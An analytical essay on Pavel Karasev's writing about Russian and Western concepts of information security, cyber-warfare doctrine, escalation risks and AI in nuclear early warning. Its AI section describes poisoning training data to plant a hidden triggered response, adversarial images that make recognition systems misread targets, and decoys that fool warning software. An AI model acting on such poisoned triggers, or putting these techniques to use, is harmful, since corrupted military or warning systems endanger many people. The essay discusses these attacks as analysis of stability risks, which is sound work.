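# Pavel Karasev on international information security, military AI and arms control

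## Karasev's work and the Russian concept of information security

Pavel Aleksandrovich Karasev is a Russian political scientist who writes on conflict between states in computer networks, on artificial intelligence in nuclear and other military systems, and on the negotiations meant to limit both. In 1998, Russia became the first country to raise his subject, information security, at the United Nations, according to Tolstukhina of the Russian International Affairs Council. PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, also a Russian source, dates the first UN resolution on it to 4 December of that year.

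Russian diplomats call the field international information security, a term that covers both technical attacks on computers and harmful influence on people's minds. Western governments use the term cybersecurity, which centres on protecting systems and data from technical attack. Karasev writes from the Russian side but often uses Western terms. His titles include "cyber defence" and "cyber warfare", although he points out that Russia's strategic planning documents do not use the prefix "cyber".

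### Career and main texts

In 2013 Karasev was a postgraduate at the Faculty of World Politics of Moscow State University. In a short conference abstract that year, *Кибероборона России и США* (Cyber Defence of Russia and the USA), Karasev (2013) compared the two countries' concepts. He stated bluntly that Russia was forced to develop its own cyber weapons because other states were slow to accept rules of conduct. As indirect evidence, he cited a Russian Defence Ministry research competition whose topics included bypassing antivirus programs and network defences.

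He then worked at the university's Institute of Information Security Issues. The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, still lists him in that post on its *Authors* page. RIAC has a project called *International Dimensions of Cybersecurity*, which aims to analyse how different states approach the subject and where they might cooperate. Karasev wrote at least two articles for RIAC, one on US cyber weapons after the G20 summit of July 2017 and one in late 2018 on the cyber strategies that the Trump administration had just published.

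By 2020 Karasev was a senior researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Primakov Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO). In 2022 he still held that post, also worked at Moscow State University's centre for information security, and had a candidate of political sciences degree, roughly equivalent to a doctorate.

His main texts date from these years at IMEMO. *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (Karasev 2020), published in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, examines how cyberattacks and artificial intelligence change the incentives of nuclear powers to strike first. *Эволюция национальных подходов к ведению кибервойны* (Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare; Karasev 2022) compares the doctrines of the United States, its main European allies and Russia, and sorts the factors that make escalation more or less likely. The *Journal of International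 Analytics* received the manuscript on 11 March 2022, about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and accepted a revised version in June.

The third text is a chapter in *Russia: Arms Control, Disarmament and International Security* (2022), IMEMO's supplement to the Russian edition of the yearbook on armaments and disarmament published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI's name is on the cover, but the chapters are Russian research and carry no endorsement from SIPRI. The previous year's supplement (2021) describes its contents as IMEMO's contribution.

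Karasev contributed a chapter on the militarisation of cyberspace to a 2018 IMEMO collection. IMEMO's publication record also lists an August 2021 article by him on the first steps of US cyber policy under Joe Biden.

Less is known about Karasev's work after 2022. On 24 August 2023 he spoke at a round table on artificial intelligence and international information security, according to a notice from Moscow State University's computing faculty (2023), which does not describe his argument. The programme of a Moscow forum that September (2023) lists him as a senior researcher at the university's centre, with a joint talk on information security among the BRICS states (the group around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). The National Association for International Information Security organised the forum, and its volume of proceedings (2023) names Karasev as one of the association's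 experts and as the translator of the foreign papers. No text of his from 2024 to 2026 has been found, nor any record of a later post, so his known arguments date from 2013 to 2022.

The forum met in the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy. Its programme listed the president's special representative for international cooperation on information security and a Defence Ministry expert, and its proceedings include a contribution from a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. Karasev works close to the people who make Russian policy. This does not mean he shares their views, but it is relevant when he reports the official position without comment.

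### Two concepts of security

Karasev's clearest account of the two concepts stands in the 2022 article. Russia, China and a number of other states, he writes, work with information security, and the United States and other Western countries with cybersecurity. The first recognises two families of threat. Information-technical threats are what Western documents call cyber threats. Information-humanitarian threats work through deliberate harmful influence on the consciousness of individuals and of society. (In his 2020 article he carries the idea of influence over to artificial minds as well, under the name of cognitive attack.)

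Karasev collects official definitions to see how far the concepts differ in practice. Some define war, some military operations and some a single attack, so they are less comparable than they first appear. The table summarizes each definition as Karasev quotes it, and the last column gives an interpretation of the wording.

| Origin | Term | What the definition covers | Does it reach people's minds? |
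|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2009; Russian Defence Ministry | Information war | A confrontation between states to damage information systems and critical structures, undermine political, economic and social systems, work on the population psychologically, or force a government's decisions | Yes, with or without an attack on a computer |
| US Defense Department | Information operations | Use of information capabilities during military operations to influence, disrupt or take over an adversary's decision-making | Yes, those of adversaries and potential adversaries |
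| US Defense Department | Cyberspace operations | Use of cyber capabilities to achieve objectives in or through cyberspace | The wording leaves it open |
| Britain, 2022 | Offensive action in cyberspace | Adding, deleting or manipulating data in systems or networks for a physical, virtual or cognitive effect | Yes, by way of the data |
| French defence ministry | Cyberattack | A malicious act of hacking, with disinformation, espionage and disruption of infrastructure among its forms | Yes, though under the heading of hacking |
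| Germany, 2016 | Cyberattack | Action through cyberspace that wholly or partly breaches the security of information systems | No |
| Moscow State University and the EastWest Institute, 2014 | Cyberwar | The highest degree of cyber conflict, in which states attack each other's cyber infrastructure as part of a military campaign, declared or not | No |

The first definition comes from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO), a security group that includes Russia, China and several Central Asian states. The last row comes from a joint project between Karasev's own university and an American think tank. Karasev rates the project's two glossaries as methodologically strong. The definition of "cyberwar" that the Russian and American experts agreed on covers attacks on infrastructure but not on the population's minds.

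No wording of this kind binds states in general. Karasev stresses that there is no accepted definition of cyberwar or of an armed attack in cyberspace, and that the UN's own expert reports on the subject contain no agreed terms. He relies on the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression as the use of armed force by one state against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another. In his view, actions in cyberspace could count as armed force in very few scenarios. Most of the hostile actions described in the table would then not legally be aggression.

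The choice of concept also determines what counts as a weapon. Karasev's RIAC article of about 2017 compares the SCO's "information weapon" with the "cyber weapon" of the Tallinn Manual, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber warfare. The SCO term covers any technology, means or method of waging information war, so Karasev concludes that practically any tool would qualify, including social networks, databases and the internet. Under the Tallinn Manual's much narrower definition, a cyber weapon must be capable, by design or use, of injuring or killing people or of damaging or destroying objects.

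Suppose a government opens thousands of false accounts in a neighbouring country and, a week before an election, spreads invented stories of ballot fraud. It steals no passwords and alters no files, and the platform works as designed. Under the SCO definition, this is clearly an attempt by one state to undermine another's political system by influencing its population. Under the German definition, there has been no attack, because every information system involved is as secure as it was before. The British wording leaves room for dispute because, read literally, posting a story does add data to a network for a cognitive effect. If the government also broke into a party's mail server and published what it found, cybersecurity in the narrow sense would cover only the break-in, while information security would cover the publication as well.

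Karasev concludes from the definitions that the concepts have been converging over the past few years. He argues that military action in the ICT environment (the Russian diplomatic term for cyberspace) now includes influence on minds as well as technical effects, whatever a given doctrine calls it.

The British and French definitions give this some support, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. Karasev quotes only one version of each country's definition, so his comparison can show overlap but hardly a trend. The American case may even count against a trend, since by his own account the Pentagon set rules for "information operations" in both peacetime and war as early as 1996. It seems more likely that the US military has long practised both kinds of action under separate names. The German definition has not visibly moved towards the Russian one.

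He adds that the convergence did not improve cooperation and that accumulated disagreements instead came into the open and practically wrecked joint work. He attributes this to differences in approach, not in how the sides understand the threats. Karasev had already warned in a RIAC article of late 2018 that the gap between the American vision of the ICT environment and the Russian and Chinese one was widening and could eventually break up the internet.

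The explanation makes sense in part. Both camps fear sabotage of power grids and foreign meddling in their politics, but they disagree over remedies, with Russia asking for binding rules and Washington relying on voluntary norms and coordinated responses with its allies. Threat and approach are hard to separate, though, because governments that all fear "harmful influence" may still disagree entirely about which influence is harmful, and therefore about the threat itself.

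### The charge of censorship

Critics of the Russian concept focus on this point. If influence on minds is a security threat, someone has to decide which influence is harmful, and in practice the state decides. A foreign broadcaster that reports on corruption, or a citizen who shares the report, may then look to the state much like the false accounts in the example above. An international agreement built on the same concept would also give governments legal grounds to suppress both.

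The critics can point to Russian practice. *The Doctrine of Information Security of …* (2026), an analysis from Argentina's National Defence University, finds that Russian doctrine aims to protect public consciousness, historical narratives and values defined by the state, and to promote international rules that favour state control of information. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Gavin Wilde and Justin Sherman (2023) suggest that if any unified Russian theory of information warfare exists, its core may well be the security of the regime.

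The agenda of the 2023 Moscow forum illustrates how much the concept can cover. One round table dealt with computer crime, another with international law, and a third with preserving traditional spiritual and moral values in the global information space. The programme for the third included a talk on the Russian Orthodox Church and the falsification of history.

The Argentine analysis lists a 2017 law on critical information infrastructure and a national system for detecting attacks among the measures that carry out the doctrine, but a government that recognised only cybersecurity could have adopted both. Rules that widen the state's access to stored communications support the critics' case much better.

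Karasev does not address the charge at length in these texts, but some of what he writes bears on it. In 2013 he described the draft convention on international information security that Russia had presented two years earlier. He reported that its aims included respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms as well as non-interference in other states' internal affairs. This answers little of the charge, because the two aims conflict whenever a government treats foreign reporting as interference, and listing both does not settle which takes priority.

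His 2018 article instead turns the criticism back on the United States. Karasev observed that the new US strategy rejected censorship and promised an open internet, yet told law enforcement agencies to work with companies on overcoming encryption and anonymity, the technologies that protect that freedom. He found a similar double standard in trade. Washington shut out suppliers from "unreliable" countries in the name of national security, while complaining of harm to American companies when other states required personal data to be stored on servers at home. The inconsistency is real, but it concerns American conduct and does not answer critics of the Russian concept. Reading a suspect's messages in a criminal case threatens privacy, whereas those critics worry about the power to decide what the public may read.

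Karasev's table of definitions could support a better reply, although he does not use it this way. If the French defence ministry counts disinformation as a form of cyberattack, Russia is not alone in facing the problem of who identifies disinformation. That weakens the contrast between Western protection of computer systems and Russian policing of opinion, but it provides no test for telling hostile manipulation from unwelcome speech. The SCO definition relies on the purpose of destabilising society and the state, which a government can attribute to almost any critic abroad.

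Arms control may be able to avoid this difficulty by using a narrower definition, as Karasev did in his earlier RIAC article. After setting out the rival terms, he offered a general definition of cyber weapons as specialised tools for damaging computer systems, networks and the information in them, expressly leaving aside influence on people. An agreement limited to such weapons would give no government a new ground for restricting speech, but it would also leave out the half of information security that sets the Russian concept apart.

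## Cyber operations, military doctrine and the risk of escalation

In 2022 Karasev published the same argument about cyber conflict twice, at length in his article for the *Journal of International Analytics* and more briefly in the Yearbook chapter *Concepts and Key Factors of Cyberwarfare*. He argues that the United States was the first to build the doctrine and forces for attacking other states' networks, that its allies are following, and that Russia had no choice but to build its own. He writes that cyberattacks happen every minute but that none has led to a serious military escalation. He attributes this to two factors and lists five others that make escalation more likely.

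### Thirty years of American doctrine

Karasev uses the United States as his model case because many studies rank its cyber capabilities first and because it largely determines NATO's policy. These are the main steps as he presents them.

| Year | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Pentagon directive on information warfare | A definition: exploiting, corrupting or destroying an adversary's information system while protecting one's own |
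| 1996 | Pentagon directive on information operations | A broader concept that applied in peacetime as well as in war |
| 2000 | Joint Vision 2020 | The aim of dominance in every domain, including information |
| 2001 | Quadrennial Defense Review | Recognition of cyberspace as a new arena of military competition |
| 2006 | National Military Strategy for Cyberspace Operations | Combined offensive and defensive operations across national borders |
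| 2010 | Cyber Command | One body to run operations and protect military networks, under the same head as the National Security Agency |
| 2011 | International Strategy for Cyberspace | A claimed right to answer hostile acts in cyberspace by all necessary means, including military force |
| 2018 | Defense Department Cyber Strategy | The concepts of persistent engagement and defend forward |

The directives of the 1990s were secret. Karasev quotes the information-warfare specialist Leigh Armistead, who explains that officials thought it very risky to write strategy for peacetime operations against other nations. By 2018 the Pentagon was publishing such strategy. Karasev finds this especially dangerous because official policy now justified and even prescribed peacetime military cyber operations on the territory of potential adversaries.

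Of the two concepts from 2018, "defend forward" means operating in networks outside the United States and confronting threats before they reach American ones, according to the news site DefenseScoop. "Persistent engagement" means challenging adversaries in this way every day. If a foreign intelligence unit were preparing malicious software on a rented server in a third country, a purely defensive force would strengthen its own networks and wait, whereas Cyber Command could now break into the server and disable the software first. The Trump administration also removed some of the lengthy approvals for offensive operations and took Cyber Command out from under Strategic Command. Karasev called the result aggressive confrontation regardless of the possible risks of escalation.

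Joe Biden promised before his election to review persistent engagement, partly because of those risks. His administration's April 2021 fact sheet on Russia neither endorsed nor softened the Trump policy, and Karasev correctly read the silence as consent to continue. The *2023 DOD Cyber Strategy Summary*, which replaced the 2018 strategy, reported that the US Department of Defense had conducted a "significant number" of operations since 2018 under its policy of defending forward.

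His description of the policy has held up less well than his forecast. In the same summary, the Department of Defense promised to stay attuned to adversaries' perceptions and to manage the risk of unintended escalation. DefenseScoop reported that the department had also concluded that cyber effects alone do not deter malicious activity. According to an analysis in the online journal War on the Rocks, the Pentagon had reaffirmed both concepts but now treated cyber operations as one tool among many. Vićić and Winger (2023) attribute the refinements to experience, above all the war in Ukraine. Outsiders can hardly check whether the department is managing the risk as promised, but "regardless of the risks" no longer fits its stated policy.

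Demand for such operations has grown. In September 2026 the Pentagon's cyber chief, Katie Sutton, said that requests for them far exceeded what its forces could carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Earlier that month officials previewed a new strategy that emphasized offensive operations, artificial intelligence and closer ties to industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*).

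### The European allies

NATO agreed in 2014 that its collective-defence clause covers cyberattacks, declared cyberspace a domain of operations in 2016 and decided in 2017 to set up a cyber operations centre. Karasev then looks at Britain, France and Germany, which together with the United States paid 86 per cent of NATO's defence spending in 2021. All three have created cyber forces. He concludes that they follow the American approach with national variations. None has adopted "persistent engagement" or "defend forward" in pure form, he finds, but he is not certain that this will last.

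France, Germany and Britain have different policies on responding to cyberattacks. French strategy allows a response, by cyber or other means, once prevention, cooperation and negotiation have failed. France's 2019 offensive doctrine requires planners to weigh the risk of escalation and of damage to civilian infrastructure. Germany's defence minister said in 2017 that her forces could respond offensively once an attack endangered their readiness to fight. Britain claims the right to respond with whatever capability suits best, including an offensive one, but Karasev notes that its policy of "active cyber defence" does not directly mention entering an adversary's networks.

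All three governments thus describe offensive action mainly as a response to something that has already happened, while the American strategy of "defend forward" is meant to act before an attack. France also moved network protection from its intelligence services to a separate body, whereas the United States put Cyber Command and its signals intelligence agency under the same leader. Karasev reports both arrangements but does not comment on the contrast. His evidence shows that the Europeans built similar commands some years later, but not that they are moving toward the same doctrine.

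### Russian doctrine and the operations blamed on Russia

Russia's armed forces first set out their position in detail in a 2011 concept. Under that concept, states should settle conflicts in the information space primarily through negotiation, conciliation or the UN Security Council. If a conflict escalates into a crisis, Russia may defend itself, alone or with others, by any means that international law allows. In 2017 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia had created information operations forces over the previous four years. One of their tasks is counter-propaganda, which fits the broad Russian concept of information security.

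Karasev concludes that Russia has followed the general trend by creating its own "information command", but that its doctrine does not set offensive operations as a task. He links this to Russian diplomacy, which seeks to prevent rather than regulate conflict in the ICT environment. He believes other states' capabilities made the new forces inevitable.

The conclusion is doubtful even as a reading of doctrine. Karasev quotes the Russian Military Doctrine of 2014, which commits Russia to using military measures only after exhausting political, diplomatic, legal, economic, informational and other non-violent instruments. The Russian concept of information war includes psychological pressure on a population, so a commitment to try informational instruments before force does not obviously restrain Russia from applying such pressure to others.

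The more serious objection is that Karasev's article examines no operation that any government has attributed to Russia. He cites the White House fact sheet of April 2021, whose title refers to "harmful foreign activities" by the Russian government, only to ask whether American policy had changed. On 10 May 2022 the European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the attack that had disabled modems on Viasat's satellite network as the invasion of Ukraine began. Karasev's revised manuscript, submitted three weeks later on 31 May, does not mention the case.

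Official accusations have since broadened. In its 2023 cyber strategy, the Pentagon accuses Russian military and intelligence units of repeatedly using cyber means to disrupt Ukrainian military logistics and sabotage civilian infrastructure. It adds that the results were limited, largely because Ukrainian networks were resilient and other countries helped. The trade publication Industrial Cyber quotes the strategy in *New 2023 DOD Cyber Strategy outlines approach to cyberspace, enhances defense priorities*.

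Karasev objects to public attribution, in which a government announces that a named state carried out a cyberattack. He writes that the culprit is "appointed", often for political reasons, without established facts, due process or proof of guilt. He had already made this point in his 2018 article on the Trump administration's strategies, which planned for allies to share intelligence, name the offender together and respond together. He wrote that Washington proposed no international body that could investigate independently and reach a judgment, so the suspects were known in advance. In his 2020 article he added that some countries accept such statements from an authoritative state without any evidence.

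Karasev is right that no such body exists, and a 2024 article in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* still treats the attribution of acts in the information space as an open question. But the lack of a court only leaves an accusation unproven; it does not make it false. It also cannot support a claim that Russia conducts no offensive operations, and Karasev is careful to say this only of Russian doctrine.

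National courts offer a partial procedure that Karasev does not consider. In September 2024, prosecutors in Maryland unsealed an indictment of Russian military intelligence officers over WhisperGate, malicious software that wiped Ukrainian government computers in January 2022. Unlike a press statement, an indictment commits prosecutors to allegations about named people and specific acts that they would have to prove at trial. It is still only an accusation, however, and it comes from an American grand jury rather than a neutral international tribunal.

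Karasev also applies a looser standard to the United States. He treats a June 2019 *New York Times* report that American agencies had penetrated Russian power facilities as a sign that Washington was carrying out the 2018 strategy. He first calls this evidence "unconfirmed", but drops the qualification later in the article when he includes the report among the factors of escalation. The Yearbook chapter adds a press report of an American cyberattack on Iranian units that same month. A political scientist can reasonably use such reports as evidence, but the same reasoning would have let Karasev discuss the operations that Western governments attribute to Russia.

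### Why cyberattacks have not led to war

Karasev identifies two restraints, difficult attribution and declared thresholds. The article puts attribution first, but the chapter puts thresholds first, with no explanation for the change.

Karasev's thresholds are public statements about which attacks a state will not tolerate. NATO members declared in 2021 that the cumulative effect of malicious cyber activity might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. This vague wording leaves NATO free to choose its response, but an attacker can cross the threshold without knowing where it is. A US presidential directive is more concrete and lists deaths, major material losses and major economic damage among the serious consequences of an attack. Karasev warns that any incident that one side perceives as crossing a "red line" could set off escalation. In 2021 Russia and the United States set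 up a joint group to agree, among other things, which infrastructure was off limits, but its work had stopped by the spring of 2022.

Karasev's argument is weakest on attribution. The ICT environment crosses borders and allows anonymity, so a victim can rarely identify an attacker quickly and accurately. Karasev lists this difficulty as a reason why attacks have not escalated, but he never explains how it restrains anyone. He writes in his next sentence that it raises the risk of mistaken responses and unintended escalation, especially if a state's systems strike back automatically.

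The missing step is probably that a government unsure who attacked it hesitates to retaliate. This holds when the damage is bearable and there is time to investigate. If a ministry loses its email for a week, its government can wait months to find out who was responsible. If the radar network of a nuclear power fails during a crisis, its leaders may have only minutes, and they are likely to blame whichever adversary they already fear. Uncertainty can therefore restrain states in ordinary times and endanger them in a crisis, so Karasev's two statements are compatible if they describe different circumstances. He partly specifies these circumstances in his 2020 article, where he calls time a critical resource for a state that plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack.

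The two restraints also weaken each other. A threat to punish whoever crosses a threshold deters only those who expect to be identified. Better attribution would make the threats more credible and false accusations less likely, but it would also remove the hesitation that Karasev credits with keeping the peace. He still considers the lack of an agreed technical framework for fast and precise attribution harmful, which suggests that he thinks the trade-off is worthwhile.

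Another, simpler explanation for the lack of military retaliation is that states have long tolerated spying. Most known cyber operations between states count as espionage, as Martynova (2025) notes in a thesis summary from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, although the number with physical consequences is growing. If most operations only steal information, the lack of retaliation is little evidence of how states would respond to a destructive attack, regardless of the thresholds or the quality of attribution.

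### Cheap weapons, false flags and Stuxnet

Karasev lists the absence of binding rules as the first danger and public attribution as the second. He offers no case in which a public accusation led to a military response, so the second danger remains a conjecture. His next factor, the low cost of cyber weapons, is better supported.

A cyber weapon is software, and people can buy its parts. The most valuable parts are zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which no protection yet exists. Buyers can find descriptions of new flaws and hire specialists on the black market. Karasev concludes that terrorists as well as states may come to possess such weapons. He also cites a Harvard Belfer Center study that found offensive cyber capabilities cheaper than traditional instruments, harder to trace and especially useful to small countries.

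Governments collect the same flaws, and Karasev describes the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which US officials have decided since 2008 whether to disclose a newly found flaw or keep it secret for surveillance, law enforcement or national security. He points out that one of the founding documents was a plan for using offensive capabilities to defend American information systems, and takes this as a hint of what "national security" covers. Britain published details of a similar process in 2018. When a government withholds a flaw, ordinary users also remain exposed because the manufacturer does not know to repair it. Karasev describes no Russian procedure for comparison, so what is known about the practice comes from the states that have disclosed theirs.

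Stuxnet is Karasev's standard example of what cyber weapons can do. In 2010 this malicious software struck Iranian nuclear facilities that had no connection to public networks. It probably arrived on a removable drive, which an employee may have planted. He does not name a perpetrator. In 2020 he cited an estimate by experts at Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, that Stuxnet cost $100 million to develop.

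He used the figure to show that even a very powerful attack requires no advanced industrial and scientific base. A hundred million dollars is far less than a nuclear arsenal costs, and a small state could raise it. But he also wrote that such an attack takes long preparation by a team of specialists with models of the targeted systems. Few terrorist groups could manage that, and nobody can buy detailed knowledge of a closed facility on the black market. The estimate is much better support for his remark that a small country can become a great cyber power than for his fear of terrorists. In the 2022 texts he omits the figure and writes only that the threshold is low.

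Low cost matters more for false-flag attacks, in which a third party disguises its attack as someone else's to provoke a conflict. During a confrontation between two nuclear powers, an intrusion into a dam's control system, much less sophisticated than Stuxnet, might be enough if the victim already expected an attack from its rival. Karasev considers dams, dykes, nuclear power stations and military systems the most dangerous targets. He cites no actual false-flag attack, and the attacker would still have to mislead investigators for as long as the crisis lasted.

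Karasev expected new attackers to come from the black market and did not predict that a state would license them. In August 2026 the White House authorised cyber companies to strike foreign targets, which Tucker (2026) compared to privateering in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*. A month later the Justice Department was still working out rules for private firms that hack cybercrime groups, according to *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A foreign government that traces an intrusion to an American company will have to decide whether the company acted under this authority, exceeded it or ignored it.

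### The laws of war and the intent to attack

Some military officials, including in NATO, believe that cyber weapons make it easier to respect the laws of war, which require armed forces to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. Commanders who believe this may find cyber weapons more attractive than bombs and use them sooner. Karasev counts this belief as a cause of escalation because he thinks it is mistaken. He says nobody can yet guarantee compliance, citing his own chapter on the militarisation of cyberspace in IMEMO's *Безопасность и контроль над вооружениями, 2017-2018* (2018) (Security and Arms Control). He also reports a legal argument that the ICT environment has no mechanism for marking systems as civilian or military.

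Karasev's evidence is that Stuxnet spread far beyond its original target. It did, but its destructive code ran only on systems with a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, and most infected computers suffered little. Stuxnet shows that an attacker can lose control of where a weapon spreads, but it is weaker evidence of indiscriminate damage. An officer who favours cyber weapons could cite it as a success.

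NotPetya is the strongest example for Karasev's argument about civilian harm, but it is among the operations that his later survey leaves out. This malicious software spread around the world in 2017. In February 2018, Britain and the United States publicly attributed it to the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility. Karasev wrote later that year that it had cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million, but he mentioned it only to explain Washington's new interest in maritime security.

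The legal position remains unsettled. Russia, China and several partners hold that many key rules of humanitarian law do not currently apply in practice to cyber incidents and need clarification, according to *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations*, a review of Russian and Western approaches.

Karasev thinks the most important factor is that some states now have both the means for cyberattacks and the intention to use them more actively, whatever the risk. His examples are all American. The 2018 strategy names Russia and China as the main adversaries, and in June 2019 the national security adviser, John Bolton, said that the purpose of offensive operations was to tell Russia, or anyone else operating against the United States, "you will pay a price".

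Bolton's sentence fits the other side of Karasev's list equally well, because it threatens punishment for a specified kind of conduct, which is how a declared threshold is supposed to deter. Persistent engagement, by contrast, commits American forces to operate continuously, without waiting for an adversary to cross a threshold. That published doctrine supports Karasev's worry about intent better than Bolton's threat does.

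## Artificial intelligence and nuclear stability

Unlike most cyberattacks, an attack on the systems that warn of a nuclear strike might leave the victim no time to investigate. In his 2020 article, Karasev considers what would happen if states also brought artificial intelligence into those systems. He concludes that AI could make nuclear war either less or more likely, depending on how states use it and how well they protect it.

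### Strategic stability, narrow and wide

Karasev starts from the definition of strategic stability in the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* of 1 June 1990. In it, the two governments agreed to seek agreements that would improve the survivability of their forces and remove incentives for a nuclear first strike. He treats the removal of those incentives as the essence of strategic stability and considers the definition still relevant thirty years later.

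Survivability matters because it affects what each side expects the other to do. If one country could destroy all of its rival's missiles in a surprise attack, it might be tempted to try during a crisis. The rival would know this and might fire first to avoid losing them. If the rival keeps some missiles on submarines that nobody can find, a surprise attack is no longer worthwhile, and both sides can wait. Stability in this sense is possible even between hostile countries with large arsenals.

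In June 2016 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin endorsed a wider concept, "global strategic stability". According to China Daily's *Global strategic stability* (2016), they said the older idea, which was built around nuclear deterrence, was outdated. Karasev reads the new concept as an attempt to cover the whole state of international security. The two governments still use it. In another joint statement in May 2025, they noted a need for more cooperation on military uses of AI, Interfax (2025) reported.

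Karasev describes the wide definition without criticising it, but his analysis of AI relies on the narrow one. This is sensible because the narrow definition lets him test any new technology by whether it makes striking first more attractive. Under the wide definition, almost any hostile act could count as a threat to stability. There is still a case for looking beyond the first strike. Karasev's IMEMO colleague Dmitry Stefanovich points out that avoiding a first strike does not prevent fighting below the nuclear threshold, where new technologies offer more and more options (Stefanovich (2025), in *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*).

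### Better warning and exposed submarines

Karasev writes that Russia has adopted launch-on-warning, a policy of firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. The policy keeps an enemy from destroying the missiles on the ground, but a false alarm could start a war. AI might reduce that risk by analysing sensor data more accurately. It could also process information faster, giving people more time to decide.

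The same ability to interpret sensor data becomes dangerous when a state uses it to find an opponent's forces. Karasev cites work suggesting that AI could expose previously safe targets, and gives the example of autonomous sea drones that detect nuclear submarines. A country whose submarines were no longer hidden would be less confident that it could retaliate, and both sides would have more reason to strike first. That country would also depend more on launching its land-based missiles in time, so any error in its warning system would be more dangerous. Karasev discusses the two effects without connecting them.

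The threat to submarines is easy to overstate. An attacker would have to find nearly all of them at about the same time, since a single survivor could still retaliate, and navies would adapt as drones improved. Stefanovich argues that almost any military step prompts a counter-step. For this reason, and because so much depends on the scenario, he thinks new technologies cannot be classed as strictly stabilizing or destabilizing.

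Karasev goes a little further, concluding that AI has an "equally great potential" to strengthen or to degrade stability. Both effects are plausible, but he measures neither, so his evidence does not support "equally". He acknowledges that nobody has experience with new technologies in nuclear command and control (the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces), so any assessment "can only be hypothetical". He also found no serious evidence that military AI would work as well as governments hoped.

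The two IMEMO researchers differ more clearly over hypersonic missiles, which are fast and hard to intercept. Karasev thought that a precise hypersonic weapon equipped with AI would probably tip the strategic balance, and that a country attacked with such weapons might respond with a nuclear first strike. Stefanovich believes that Russia's hypersonic weapons have so far been more stabilizing than destabilizing, and that non-nuclear ones let a state delay using nuclear weapons. His view is hard to reconcile with his own remark that the perceived scale of a threat is crucial, because a government whose command posts are minutes away from such a missile is unlikely to find it stabilizing.

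### Weak AI and cognitive attack

Karasev distinguishes "weak" from "strong" AI. Weak AI performs strictly defined tasks, such as recognising images or speech. It does not set its own goals, does not always have safeguards for detecting its own mistakes, and imitates certain thought processes without self-awareness. In 2020 he classed every AI system in practical use as weak.

The speed and quality of weak AI depend, in his account, on three conditions:

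- an accurate model of the process in question, which takes enough good specialists;
- a large body of data, which depends on how a country collects, stores, protects and shares it;
- computing power, which depends on access to data centres and supercomputers.

Good training data are hardest to obtain for missile warning. Engineers can record test launches, space launches and false alarms, but nobody has recorded a large nuclear attack. They would have to train the system partly on simulations, and it might then perform very well on familiar events but badly in a real attack. Karasev mentions the difficulty of obtaining good data only in general terms.

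An attacker can also tamper with training data to plant what Karasev calls a "cognitive bomb", a hidden response that a particular pattern later sets off. After training, an attacker who understands the algorithm can prepare inputs that the system will misread. Karasev cites experiments in which tiny changes to an image completely changed what a recognition system reported. In one, researchers got a Google system to mistake a rifle for a helicopter.

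Karasev proposes the term "cognitive attack weapons" for tools that influence how natural or artificial minds process and absorb information. He argues that ordinary computer security does not cover such attacks, because they exploit flaws in how an algorithm handles data and the attacker may not need to break into anything. Encryption can show that an image came from the right satellite and was not altered on the way, but not that the system will interpret it correctly. An enemy could build a decoy that the software takes for a missile launcher, even if every password and firewall works as intended.

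This is a good argument about machines, but the idea is older than Karasev suggests when he calls for a "new" concept. Russian military theorists had long written about reflexive control, passing an opponent specially prepared information so that he "voluntarily" makes the decision one wants. The American author T. L. Thomas notes in *Рефлексивное управление в России* (Reflexive Control in Russia) that the method can be used against human or machine "decision processors".

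Applying the term to human minds also brings back the problem of censorship, because nobody can check a reader for manipulation the way engineers can check whether software has mistaken a rifle for a helicopter.

Karasev had already written about influence on people in *Content in New Media as an instrument of interfering* (Modern Diplomacy, 2019). He based that article on the Thomas theorem, a statement by the American sociologist William Isaac Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences". Karasev argues that most people cannot check distant events for themselves, so they act on the picture they get from the parts of the global media they trust. He calls the media a "third reality", alongside objective and subjective reality.

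An information campaign has two stages. Its organisers first replace the facts in people's minds with a media event that suits their purpose. Then, once people accept the event as real, they also accept the actions that seem to follow from it, such as an invasion. The organisers refresh the story whenever interest fades. Karasev proposes detecting a campaign's early signs and running a counter-operation before people believe the false story.

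Karasev's examples include the vial that Colin Powell held up before the Iraq war, the use of chemical weapons in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England. Powell's case fits the Thomas theorem well, because the Iraqi weapons he described did not exist. But somebody did poison Skripal, and international inspectors confirmed the British findings about the nerve agent. By listing the two together, Karasev assumes, without showing it, that the accusation against Russia was as false as the one against Iraq. *Thomas Theorem, methodology of Information Operations and applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Karasev, Sokolov and Sharyapov, 2021) returns to the theorem and also assesses how AI affects the ability to conduct and counter information operations.

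### One missile warning, three outcomes

The theorem also applies to missile warnings, since a false alarm that leaders believe can have real consequences. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis. One, which has a launch-on-warning policy, receives a satellite report of five missiles rising from its opponent's territory. The missiles would take about half an hour to arrive.

If the AI works as intended, it compares the five points of heat with earlier recordings and reports within seconds that they match sunlight on high clouds. The benefit Karasev has in mind is that officers who might have spent ten minutes on the comparison can use the time to wait for radar, which shows nothing.

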